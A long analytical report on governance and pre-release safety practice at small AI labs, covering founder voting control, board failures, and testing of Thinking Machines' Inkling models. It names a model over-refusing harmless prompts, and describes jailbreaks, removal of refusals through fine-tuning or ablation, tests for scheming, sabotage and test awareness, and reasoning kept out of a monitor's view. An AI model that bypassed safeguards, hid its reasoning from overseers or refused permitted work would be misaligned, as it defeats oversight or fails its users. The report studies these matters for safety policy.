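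This describes a business plan, not a voting arrangement, but the plan is fragile unless the founders also have voting control. A board controlled by impatient investors could drop it at the next meeting.

SSI has so far stayed independent. Meta tried and failed to buy it in 2025, according to i-SCOOP. A sale could have given investors a quick profit and put SSI's research inside a company with products to sell. Its continued independence is decent evidence that a founder-led lab can resist commercial pressure, although outsiders can't tell whether Sutskever's votes prevented a sale or whether the investors also preferred to wait.

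That July, only about a year after the founders made their promise, Daniel Gross left SSI for Meta, which had tried to buy the lab. Gross was one of SSI's three founders and its chief executive, a role Sutskever then took over. Depending on the contracts, a founder who leaves may even keep the special votes.

Founders who stay can change their minds too. They may come to believe that a rival is about to win, or need money for the next training run. If they then abandoned the original plan, the votes that had protected it would keep others from overruling them. Investors also give the most generous terms to the founders they most want to back, who may be careful people but weren't selected for being careful.

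Putting an expiry date on founders' special votes would help with part of this. The votes can lapse when a founder leaves, when the founder's stake falls below some level, or after a fixed number of years. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American shareholders, recommends a limit of seven years for listed companies. That is a long time in AI; seven years ago, one of the best public language models was GPT-2, which struggled to stay coherent for a page.

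The safety argument for founder control is that a founder can refuse investors who want a faster release. That requires the power to block a release, but not the power to publish a model when everyone else on the board objects. A charter could require the consent of both the founder and a majority of the independent directors before the lab publishes weights, without weakening the founder's protection from impatient investors.

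Independent directors who must approve releases could be timid or badly informed, and they might hold up harmless models while rivals published similar ones. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring their consent only for releases that it can't undo, or for models that reach a certain level in dangerous-capability tests. It would also have to stop the founder from replacing directors who refuse consent, which super-voting shares would otherwise make easy.

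### Murati's own warning

Murati has made much of the case against founder control. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Emily Chang asked her whether people should trust the leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Murati replied that governance "should not hinge on one person" and called for checks and balances, according to the transcript, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She thought people pay too much attention to leaders' characters and too little to how companies make decisions, because even well-meaning people can misjudge the consequences of a choice.

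This is hard to reconcile with a board vote that outweighs everyone else's. Murati was talking about the industry in general, and she may have accepted the reported terms for good reasons. In 2023 she was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive after its board fired Altman, and she told Chang that the company would quite likely have imploded if she hadn't acted. Someone who has watched a board nearly destroy a company might reasonably want protection from another board. But that reason still relies on one person's good judgment, which she says isn't enough.

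Her remedy is openness. She said involving more people means sharing knowledge and tools, and that this was partly why her lab took a more open approach. But outsiders can study a model's weights only after the lab publishes them, when it is too late to hold them back, so openness can't replace someone inside the company with the power to delay a release.

Murati may soon have an opportunity to change the terms. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* named Accel, an existing investor, as the likely leader of the lab's next funding round. Startups usually amend their charters when they issue a new class of shares, so the lab will probably be revising its charter anyway. Garfinkle notes that founders have to keep earning terms like these, and that investors tend to insist on more traditional ones after a mediocre performance. Investors are unlikely to demand that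 of a lab whose value has more than tripled, so any change would probably have to come from Murati.

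## What independent boards have achieved

How much a lab loses by having no independent directors depends on what these directors do at other companies. At most startups, they settle arguments between founders and investors, which is useful but very different from checking whether a product is dangerous.

### Who sits on a startup's board

Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with Form D filings, which companies submit to the federal securities regulator when they sell shares privately, and classified many of the directors by hand.

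The average board had 4.5 members, with about two investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors. At the first funding round, founders and other executives most often had the majority (47% of companies). After the second round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who held the deciding vote when the two sides disagreed. At that stage, neither side had a majority at about 36% of companies. By the fourth round, investors had the majority at 62% of companies.

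Giving independent directors the deciding vote suggests that they are there for more than advice, since a startup that only wanted advice could set up an advisory board with no votes. Ewens and Malenko think founders and investors each want a neutral person who will stop the other side from abusing its power. Their data fit this explanation. When an early investor had a record of replacing chief executives, a startup was 19% more likely to have an independent director with the deciding vote. Startups were less likely to have one when their investors had backed the same founder before. As a company gets closer to going public, its independent directors become more like advisers.

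Independent directors who help settle disputes over selling a startup or replacing its chief executive have a narrower job than safety oversight, because both sides want the company to be worth more. The legal scholar Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that these directors keep their seats only as long as the founders and investors want them there. Elizabeth Pollman, another legal scholar, argued in *Startup Governance* (2019) that overlapping roles at startups help explain why monitoring fails. A founder, for example, may be a large shareholder, a director and the chief executive at once.

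An ordinary independent director would add little safety oversight to a lab unless overseeing safety was part of that director's job. A founder with a weighted vote, such as Murati reportedly has, also removes the director's power to mediate by breaking ties, because the board never ties.

Founders were gaining power relative to investors long before the AI boom. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round among startups that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25% among those that first raised money in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute this to plentiful capital, which let founders bargain harder. They also found that investor control became less common in industries where Amazon's cloud computing service, launched in 2006, had reduced the money a startup needed. The terms at Thinking Machines suggest that competition among investors can matter more than how much money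 a startup needs. Frontier labs need billions for chips, which would otherwise be expected to weaken their founders' position.

### Theranos

Theranos is the standard example of a distinguished board that failed. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, when she was 19, and said its devices could run many kinds of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Investors put in more than $700 million and valued the company at about $9 billion.

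Theranos's directors at various times included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, two former senators and several retired military commanders. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, and another director had run the Centers for Disease Control, but the board had no specialist in laboratory testing. According to John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, gave her own shares 100 votes each in 2013 and ended up with more than 99% of the votes.

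But the board had failed before that. Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018) describes how Avie Tevanian, a director who had run software at Apple, repeatedly asked in 2007 about missed deadlines and revenue that never arrived. He resigned under pressure. A few months later, two executives told the board that Holmes was exaggerating revenue forecasts. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in a single meeting.

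The Theranos board failed first at reviewing the evidence, one of the four jobs of oversight. Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. A director could have found this out by insisting on seeing the laboratory's own validation data and having an expert read it. Without that information, the directors had little basis for challenging Holmes. They gave up a chance to stop her in 2008, and after 2013 they no longer had the votes. Accountability came from former employees, a journalist, federal inspectors and finally a jury, which convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors.

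A lab could easily make the same mistake by filling its board with retired generals, none of whom can interpret a dangerous-capability evaluation. The comparison has limits, because Holmes was hiding the truth from her board. A founder who sincerely underestimates a model's risks has less reason to hide the test results, so a competent director would have a much better chance of spotting those risks.

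### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company and no shareholders to answer to. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the company had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" because its mission took precedence over profit.

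On November 17, 2023, the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and the chairman, Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the other four directors told Altman that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

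Investors began pressing for Altman's return the next day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die, and one of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On November 19 the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

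Microsoft's offer decided the outcome. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal three days earlier. On November 22 the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every remaining director except D'Angelo agreed to step down, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings.

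The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody had outvoted them or taken them to court. But employees and investors could make the company worthless if the directors used that power. A small lab is even more vulnerable, since losing a few dozen employees could put it out of business. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to side with a founder who makes those shares valuable.

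People still disagree about why the board fired Altman. Fried and Reiter think concern about safety was at least part of the reason, while *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust instead. The board was short of information, and reportedly did not learn of ChatGPT's release until after the launch. It gave the staff almost no evidence for its complaint about Altman, which made it easy for them to take his side.

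The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could delay a release. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened everyone's job and shares. Delaying one model for three months would have threatened much less, and most of the staff might have complained but kept working.

OpenAI now has a body for that kind of decision, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the commercial company's board. But Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision, so the committee has to step in to stop a release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on the committee's powers when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and they could do so because OpenAI had started as a charity. They couldn't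 insist on the same powers at a lab that started as an ordinary company.

Murati and Sutskever both left OpenAI in 2024. Fried and Reiter count such departures as part of the damage from the board's action, which may have driven out some of the people who cared most about safety. Murati and Sutskever might have left even if the board had not acted.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company is a public benefit corporation but didn't think that status was enough on its own. So in 2023 Anthropic set up a trust with places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though Anthropic picked the first group.

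As Anthropic raised money, the trust went from appointing one of five directors to appointing four of seven. It can also remove the directors it appoints. According to Fried and Reiter, its four appointees in April 2026 were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, Vas Narasimhan of the drugmaker Novartis, and Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Because Amodei is an insider, the trust's appointments alone did not give outsiders a majority.

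When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each of the seven founders appears to have owned slightly less than 2% of the company early that year, so most of those votes must come from special rights.

The founders' votes still don't let them replace the trust's directors directly. Four of the seven directors can normally outvote the rest, which is much more power than the board of Thinking Machines reportedly has. There may be exceptions, because before the share offering some decisions needed either the consent of an investor-appointed director or the support of 61% of the board, and four out of seven is only 57%. Anthropic kept the list of those decisions private.

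A large enough majority of shareholders can also get rid of the trust by rewriting its terms without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers, writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), called this "a kind of failsafe" and said the required majority would rise over time, but didn't give the figure. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the trust alone if humanity is plainly at risk, partly because they fear public criticism, and to use the failsafe only against trustees who seem unreasonable.

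The share offering may have changed who benefits from the failsafe. If the failsafe still exists and its votes are counted in the ordinary way, other investors can't use it without the founders, but the founders could use it with enough allies. In that case, the trust's independence depends a good deal on the founders' goodwill.

It is also unclear whether the directors have to approve a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that the company leave such decisions to the board. The trust already had the right to appoint a majority of the board when Anthropic loosened a safety commitment in February 2026. The company had previously paused work on models that might be dangerous, but said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released something comparable. The directors may have thought this was sensible, but a board chosen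 for its attachment to the mission won't always pick the stricter rule.

### Who can enforce a mission

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have very different legal structures, and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Google's parent company is an ordinary corporation, so if its conduct looks much like Anthropic's, Anthropic's trust may have little effect. But comparing three companies that compete in the same market can't show what Anthropic would have done without its trust.

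The study's announcement, Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), suggests that outsiders can get some leverage once AI companies go public, through shareholder campaigns and the stricter disclosure rules for listed companies. Neither is available at a private lab with a dozen investors. Securities fraud law does cover private companies, as the case against Elizabeth Holmes showed, but it protects investors from deception, so a founder who tells them that a model will be released with little testing hasn't defrauded them.

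### Weiss's case against safety guardians

Weiss doubts that giving control to outsiders with a public mission, whom he calls "Alignment Stewards", would work at most AI startups. One reason is that people without formal control can still have a lot of power over a company. Investors provide money in stages, so a startup running out of cash has to listen to them. Big technology companies supply the chips, and a star founder can threaten to leave.

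He illustrates this with a startup whose guardian wants only what is best for society. A safety feature would make the product worth 10 units more to society, but developing it takes time. The investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately. If the startup closes, society gets 0.

| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian's response to the threat | What the threat costs society |
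|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Refuses, and the startup closes | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Refuses, and the startup closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases without the feature | 10 |

The product in the top row is harmful even with the feature, so the guardian would never have released it and the threat changes nothing. In the middle row, the threat deprives society of a product that the feature would have made worthwhile. In the bottom row, even a completely honest guardian gives way, because a useful product without the feature is better than no product. More generally, if the product is worth V without the feature, the threat makes society worse off by V + 10 when V is between −10 and 0, and by 10 when V is above 0.

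The example works only if the investor's threat is believable. An investor who closes a lab also destroys its own stake, and a lab that has just raised $2 billion can ignore the threat until it needs money for its next training run. At a small frontier lab, the founder may be harder to replace than any investor, so a founder's threat to leave could put a guardian in the same position.

Weiss also questions whether guardians would make better decisions. Founders have usually worked on their technology for years, while directors see it a few times a year. A guardian who distrusts the founder might block a harmless product or miss a fault that an engineer would notice. Weiss thinks this matters most when the danger lies in how a system behaves, and less when it lies in the system's effects on society.

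Theranos is a fair warning against choosing directors for their fame. Directors need to know enough to judge the evidence and to hire an external tester when it seems weak, but they don't need to know more than the founder. Elizabeth Holmes knew far more about the company's devices than its directors did, but this didn't protect anyone because she had strong reasons to conceal the problems.

Fried and Reiter worry instead that guardians will do too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board whose independent members chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those members announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. After a long public fight, Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, so the directors' decision led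 to the opposite of what they wanted.

By this count, the only two companies with guardians whom investors could not remove were Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both had a public crisis. Two companies are a very small sample, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had worked for about twenty years. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The cases do show that a power to override everyone on everything invites a fight over the whole company. A narrower power, limited to irreversible releases, gives the other side less to fight about.

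In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control, but the two attorneys general objected and the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI would probably not have made the proposal if formal power were as empty as Weiss's argument might suggest. Weiss himself accepts that formal control matters, and he advises asking whose departure would hurt the company most.

### What a small lab could adopt cheaply

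Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. A lab of 100 people is also unlikely to set up a trust like Anthropic's, but it could adopt some smaller measures in a few weeks that require little beyond legal fees and one person's time.

The simplest option is to appoint one independent director with access to test results. Directors already have a legal right to inspect company records, so the lab mainly has to promise to send the results, and a list of the tests it skipped, at least two weeks before a release. The director should be able to understand the results and should have a small budget for outside help. A fixed fee would be better than the usual grant of shares, because at a $12 billion valuation even a thousandth of the company is worth $12 million, which would give the director a strong reason to want the next release to go well.

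If the founder can remove this director at will, the lab still gets an informed critic, and many founders would listen to one. But a founder who stops listening can remove the director and end their access. Delaware law offers a partial remedy. If a company's charter staggers its directors' terms, so that only some are up for election each year, shareholders can normally remove a director mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct. A founder who controls both the board and the shareholder vote could amend the charter, but the change would be public. The Ben & Jerry's case shows how an owner might try to get around such protection. The company's new parent imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' service, which forced out the chair and two others, and the directors are challenging it in court.

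A lab could also adopt a written rule requiring a second signature on every release, perhaps from its head of safety. It could enforce the rule in software, so that nobody can upload the weights without approval from two accounts. This would prevent a rushed or careless release and make at least one person other than the founder read the results and sign the decision.

The rule is much weaker against a determined founder, who can fire the person refusing to sign and appoint someone more agreeable. The refusal would still leave a dated record, which could be valuable evidence in a later lawsuit or investigation. The lab could strengthen the rule by making any new signatory wait 30 days before approving a release, which would give the person who refused, and anyone else with influence over the founder, some time to act.

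**A right to notify outsiders** is the safeguard that holds up best when the founder can remove the person who has it, because a contract can let that person keep the right after being dismissed. The lab would name the recipients in advance, such as its main investors and a government AI safety office, and agree not to sue over a notice sent to them. To protect trade secrets, the notice could be limited to the type of risk, the test that raised the concern, and confirmation that the lab was going ahead with the release. Firing the person would then give them a reason to send the notice, and a founder who knew this might delay the release instead.

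A notice can't stop anything unless it reaches someone with some power over the lab, and for open weights it has to arrive before publication. OpenAI's directors had far more legal power in 2023 than such a contract would give anyone, but they entered their dispute without a case they were ready to show to the staff or to Microsoft. Someone who has read the test results and can pass on a specific objection would at least have a case to present.

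Several small labs could share one guardian. Weiss suggests that professional guardians might serve many startups at once, which would make them cheaper for each. A guardian with several clients would also lose a smaller share of their income if one client fired them, but may go easy on all of them in the hope of attracting more.

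## What small labs tested before releasing their models

Thinking Machines did a good deal of safety testing before it published Inkling's weights on July 15, 2026, although board members other than the founder reportedly could not have forced it to. The lab included a short summary of the testing in the model card that day and published a fuller account, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, on July 31.

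### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

The lab's own evaluations fell into three groups. The most serious group covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These tests measured Inkling's knowledge of such subjects and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, which is harder. For example, a model can describe a laboratory technique but be unable to help someone whose experiment keeps failing.

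Another group of tests covered ordinary misuse, both in direct requests for harmful content and in tasks where the model acts through software tools. The lab also wrote its own test, which paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones. The prompts were in 17 languages and took the form of text, images and audio. The format matters because a model that refuses a typed request might answer the same request in a voice recording.

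In all three groups, Thinking Machines found Inkling's results in line with those of other open-weight models. It then gave four outside organisations early access:

- Scale AI, a data company part-owned by Meta, tried to make Inkling break the lab's rules for its behaviour.
- Handshake AI, which recruits specialists to train and test models, looked at how Inkling treats vulnerable people. Its subjects were suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
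- FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tried to get help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, looked for signs of loss of control. It checked whether Inkling schemes, sabotages work or can tell that it is in a test.

This is a respectable list for a company of about 100 people, and the testers saw the model before release, when warnings are most useful. But the lab chose the testers and made the final decision. An audit would also have checked whether the lab's claims were true.

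The lab reported in a single sentence that all four testers had found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. A reader can't tell which finding came from which tester, or whether FAR.AI's result, which matters most for biological weapons, was a clear pass or a close call.

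### Removing the refusals

Thinking Machines ran its CBRN and cyber tests on versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It did this because it accepts that refusals are not a lasting safeguard for an open model. Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have traced refusal in some models to a single direction in their internal activity, which a user can remove, and to the first few tokens of the reply.

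The most useful test of the release was the one on altered models, because they came closest to what an attacker would have. The lab found that these models gave no new help with CBRN or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do, but a well-funded attacker could also train it to do more, for example by rewarding it each time it breaks into a practice computer. OpenAI tried roughly this in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models, training a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking tasks to estimate the worst case. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI for the approach, but describes training Inkling only to comply with requests. Its result is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a skilled group could get out of Inkling.

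Test results also depend on which version the testers had. Thinking Machines Lab previewed Inkling-Small on July 15 and published its weights on July 30. In between, it trained the preview version on coding tasks for two more weeks, so anyone who tested only the preview would have tested a model that was worse at coding than the released one. In its July 31 account, the lab doesn't specify which version was tested. Repeating the most important tests on the final model would take a few days and show whether the results apply to it.

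A more durable safeguard might be to remove documents containing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. Much of what someone needs to know to make a pathogen is in particular documents about materials, conditions and procedures, and a model may be unable to work it out by reasoning alone. Thinking Machines cites early research in which filtering training data this way lowered scores on tests of harmful capability and left unrelated abilities intact.

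The lab calls this an open research question, and a user could still give the model the documents that were filtered out. Filtering also looks less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. According to the model card, Thinking Machines Lab filtered Inkling's data partly "to advance safety or other objectives", which doesn't make clear whether it removed any dangerous biology material.

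### The published scores

The only safety scores in Inkling's model card come from two public benchmarks, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. Scale AI, which made FORTRESS, also did some of the outside testing. *FORTRESS* (2025) describes 500 prompts that human experts wrote to trick a model into helping with threats to national security and public safety, such as weapons or organised crime. They paired each prompt with a harmless one, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They also wrote four to seven questions for grading the answer to each harmful prompt.

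StrongREJECT is a set of requests for plainly forbidden things. This table combines results from Inkling's model card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Developer | FORTRESS, harmful prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
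| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

All of these models scored above 98% on StrongREJECT, so it doesn't help compare them, but their FORTRESS scores differ clearly. Inkling resisted harmful prompts better than all five open models in its model card and still did well on harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored better on both. Claude Fable 5 resisted harmful prompts best, but its score on harmless prompts suggests that it also refused many honest users.

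Inkling's score of 78.0% on FORTRESS means that it either failed on about 110 of the 500 prompts or gave, on average, about 22% of the harmful content the graders were looking for, depending on how the lab calculated the score. FORTRESS also has a private set of prompts, which a lab can't train its model to pass. The card doesn't specify which set the lab used.

These benchmarks measure refusals, which anyone who downloads Inkling can remove. For an open model, the CBRN and cyber scores of the version without refusals matter more. Thinking Machines Lab reported the refusal scores to a tenth of a percentage point but described the CBRN and cyber results only in words, so the public has no figures for how much Inkling could help someone make a pathogen. The lab also gave only a description of its loss-of-control results, which it said were "materially below frontier capabilities".

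Labs have a decent reason to keep the questions in such tests secret, because an attacker might learn from them what to ask. That reason is much weaker for the scores. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the lab had reported that Inkling without refusals passed 40% of the biology tasks and the best rival open model passed 43%. An attacker would learn little from those scores beyond which model to download, while other researchers would have something to check.

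The day after the launch, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a popular blog about AI models, called the lab's card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". He liked the release in general but found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document about training data. The card's safety section has fewer than 300 words, which is too few to report the results of three groups of internal tests, four outside testers and a fine-tuning study, though a longer card would not necessarily be more informative.

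Inkling-Small's card repeats that section almost word for word, although the smaller model did worse on harmful prompts than three of the five other developers' open models in the comparison. In both cards, Thinking Machines admits that the model sometimes complies when a user disguises a harmful request as role-play or words it indirectly. The lab considers this normal for an open model and advises developers to add a separate filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard. This is good advice for businesses putting the model into an app, but a criminal running a private copy would leave the filter out.

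### The marginal-risk standard

Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights because it concluded that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a marginal-risk standard, under which a release is acceptable if it adds little to what available models can already do.

The rule makes sense for a lab that is behind. If a criminal can already download GLM 5.2, withholding a weaker model protects almost nobody and deprives everyone who would use it well. Thinking Machines also applied the rule with some care, writing that not advancing the most dangerous capabilities was "important but not sufficient" for release. A model can add risk by making an existing capability easier to use, so the lab considered Inkling's handling of images and sound, how easily people could customise it, and how many could access it.

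Two models with the same dangerous skills could pose quite different risks if one needs much more hardware, because fewer people could run it. Even in compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, which rules out most individuals. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and can run on one of Nvidia's best chips.

The trouble comes when many labs use the same rule one after another. Let r₀ be the risk from the best open model today, and suppose each lab may exceed the best open model by a small amount ε. After n releases, the risk can be as high as

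r₀ + nε.

No lab has broken the rule, but the total has no upper limit.

A lab that stayed at or below the level of existing models wouldn't cause this drift, but tests are too imprecise to enforce that limit. Suppose a test of dangerous skills has 100 tasks and the best open model passes half of them. The standard error of its score, a measure of how much luck affects it, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is about 7 points. A new model would therefore have to score about 14 points higher before the lab could be reasonably confident that it was more dangerous.

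A lab could therefore publish a model that scored 10 points higher and honestly report no clear difference. If four labs did this in turn, the best open model would go from 50% to 90%. Longer tests would detect smaller differences, and so would comparing the two models task by task on the same tasks. A lab that writes "in line with other open models" should also state the smallest difference its tests could have detected.

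Capabilities can rise much faster than in that example. Artificial Analysis scored Inkling-Small at 5% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of work that a model does on its own, and scored Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released about three months later, at 46%. The test didn't measure dangerous skills, which may have grown more slowly. But if they grew at anything like that rate, a model "comparable to existing open models" in November could be far more dangerous than one that fitted the same description in July.

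Earlier releases also help labs build the next ones. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Kimi K2.5 was also in Inkling's safety comparison, so Moonshot's decision to publish its weights made Inkling easier to build and to justify. The lab most willing to publish sets the standard for the others, including any that would have been more careful if they had gone first.

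A fixed limit would stop the drift. For instance, a lab could promise never to publish a model's weights if the version without refusals can guide a novice through a set share of the steps towards a pathogen, whatever its rivals have released. One objection is that once any lab breaks the limit, restraint by the others disadvantages their users and protects few people. This is a strong argument against making a lab withhold a weaker model than one people can already download. But the limit would still apply to the first lab to reach it, whose decision would matter most and whose release might look like just another small step under the marginal-risk standard.

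Thinking Machines has not yet set a limit of this kind. In a July post, it described its approach as a high-level framework and "not a complete release standard". It still had to decide what evidence would justify wider access, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause a release and how to measure whether society is ready for a release. It said it would publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions, which are findings that would halt a release. In November, the lab was still citing the July post for its approach.

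Until a lab writes down its stop conditions, its founder can decide what counts as too dangerous after seeing how good the new model is. That is a bad time to decide, because the lab has already spent the money and wants to launch. A small staff is no excuse for waiting. Magic, a coding startup with about two dozen people, published a framework in 2024 that promised to have tests for dangerous capabilities ready by the time its models passed a set score on a public coding benchmark, and to halt development if the tests weren't ready. Because the framework was public, outsiders could have known what Magic had promised even if it broke the promise.

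### Releasing a model in stages

A lab can also reduce the risk by widening access gradually, while it can still reverse the decision. Thinking Machines suggests starting with selected defenders, who could use the model on the lab's servers to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Some of them could then fine-tune it to build better defences, and trusted researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anybody could download the weights. The lab could stop at any stage, and a model that is too risky to publish this year might be safe to publish later, when defences have improved.

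The most interesting stage is hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines sells through a service called Tinker. Customers can retrain a model while the weights stay on the lab's servers. The lab acknowledges that this allows more misuse than a chat interface does, but it can watch what customers do and cut them off. Customers get much of what they want from an open model, and the lab earns money while it waits to release the weights, so staging a release costs Thinking Machines much less than it would cost a lab without such a service.

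The lab's record so far is mixed. It published Inkling's weights on the day it announced the model, before it had described these stages. It published Inkling-Small's weights 15 days after the preview, once it had finished testing.

The release of Inkling 2 Small came closest to the plan. On November 5, Thinking Machines Lab made the model available on Tinker with closed weights and said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished. This was better than publishing the weights the same day, because the lab could still act on what the testers found.

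However, the lab had already announced a release week and a licence. It made the release conditional on finishing the tests, but didn't say what result would count as a failure. A public date makes it awkward for a company to act on bad test results, especially when the release would give it the best open model from outside China. It isn't clear whether the lab kept to its date or what the testers found.

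One week is also very short. It might be enough to notice an obvious way around the safeguards, but a hospital that has to test each software update before installing it would need much longer to benefit from an early warning. Users of the programming tool OpenCode had already tried early versions of the model under the name Fledge-Alpha, but the lab said it ran that trial to measure the model's coding ability.

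On November 20 the lab returned to a same-day release with Inkling 2 Mini, a much smaller model that needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop. A quicker release was reasonable because the model is weaker than Inkling 2 Small. But many people can run it, and the lab had promised to consider wide access.

The release also included unusually informative safety research. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, which lets it do more reasoning without writing out that extra reasoning. This could make the model harder to supervise, because developers often monitor models by reading the reasoning they write before answering.

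Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives results for a research model that can repeat layers a variable number of times. Without writing out its reasoning, the model could handle tasks of about 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with. Its written reasoning got shorter but remained readable, and it showed no increase in its tendency to sabotage tasks.

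These results are reassuring about models that can do only very short tasks without writing out their reasoning, but less reassuring about larger models with the same design. The lab also published the research model, so other people can check the results. Since the lab could report numbers for these experiments, it could also report them for at least some of its weapons and cyberattack tests.

### How other small labs compare

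Thinking Machines looks fairly careful next to some of the other labs. The table shows one release from each of four labs.

| Release | From announcement to weights | Safety results from the lab | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Same day | No dangerous-capability results in the first paper; a later version added safety benchmarks | None named |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Same day | Scores from its own attempts to make the model misbehave | None named |
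| Thinking Machines Inkling (July 2026) | Same day | Scores for refusals; other results in words | Four |
| Reflection Beam (October 2026) | 11 days after early access | Tools for measuring how customisation changes the guardrails; test results unclear | Unclear |

DeepSeek added safety benchmarks to its R1 paper when Nature published it in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. That month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported tests of DeepSeek's models. The most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 36.0% on FORTRESS suggests that the company still puts less effort into safeguards than its rivals.

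Written safety frameworks have been rare outside the largest companies. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) each committed to publishing one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. When METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, neither was among them.

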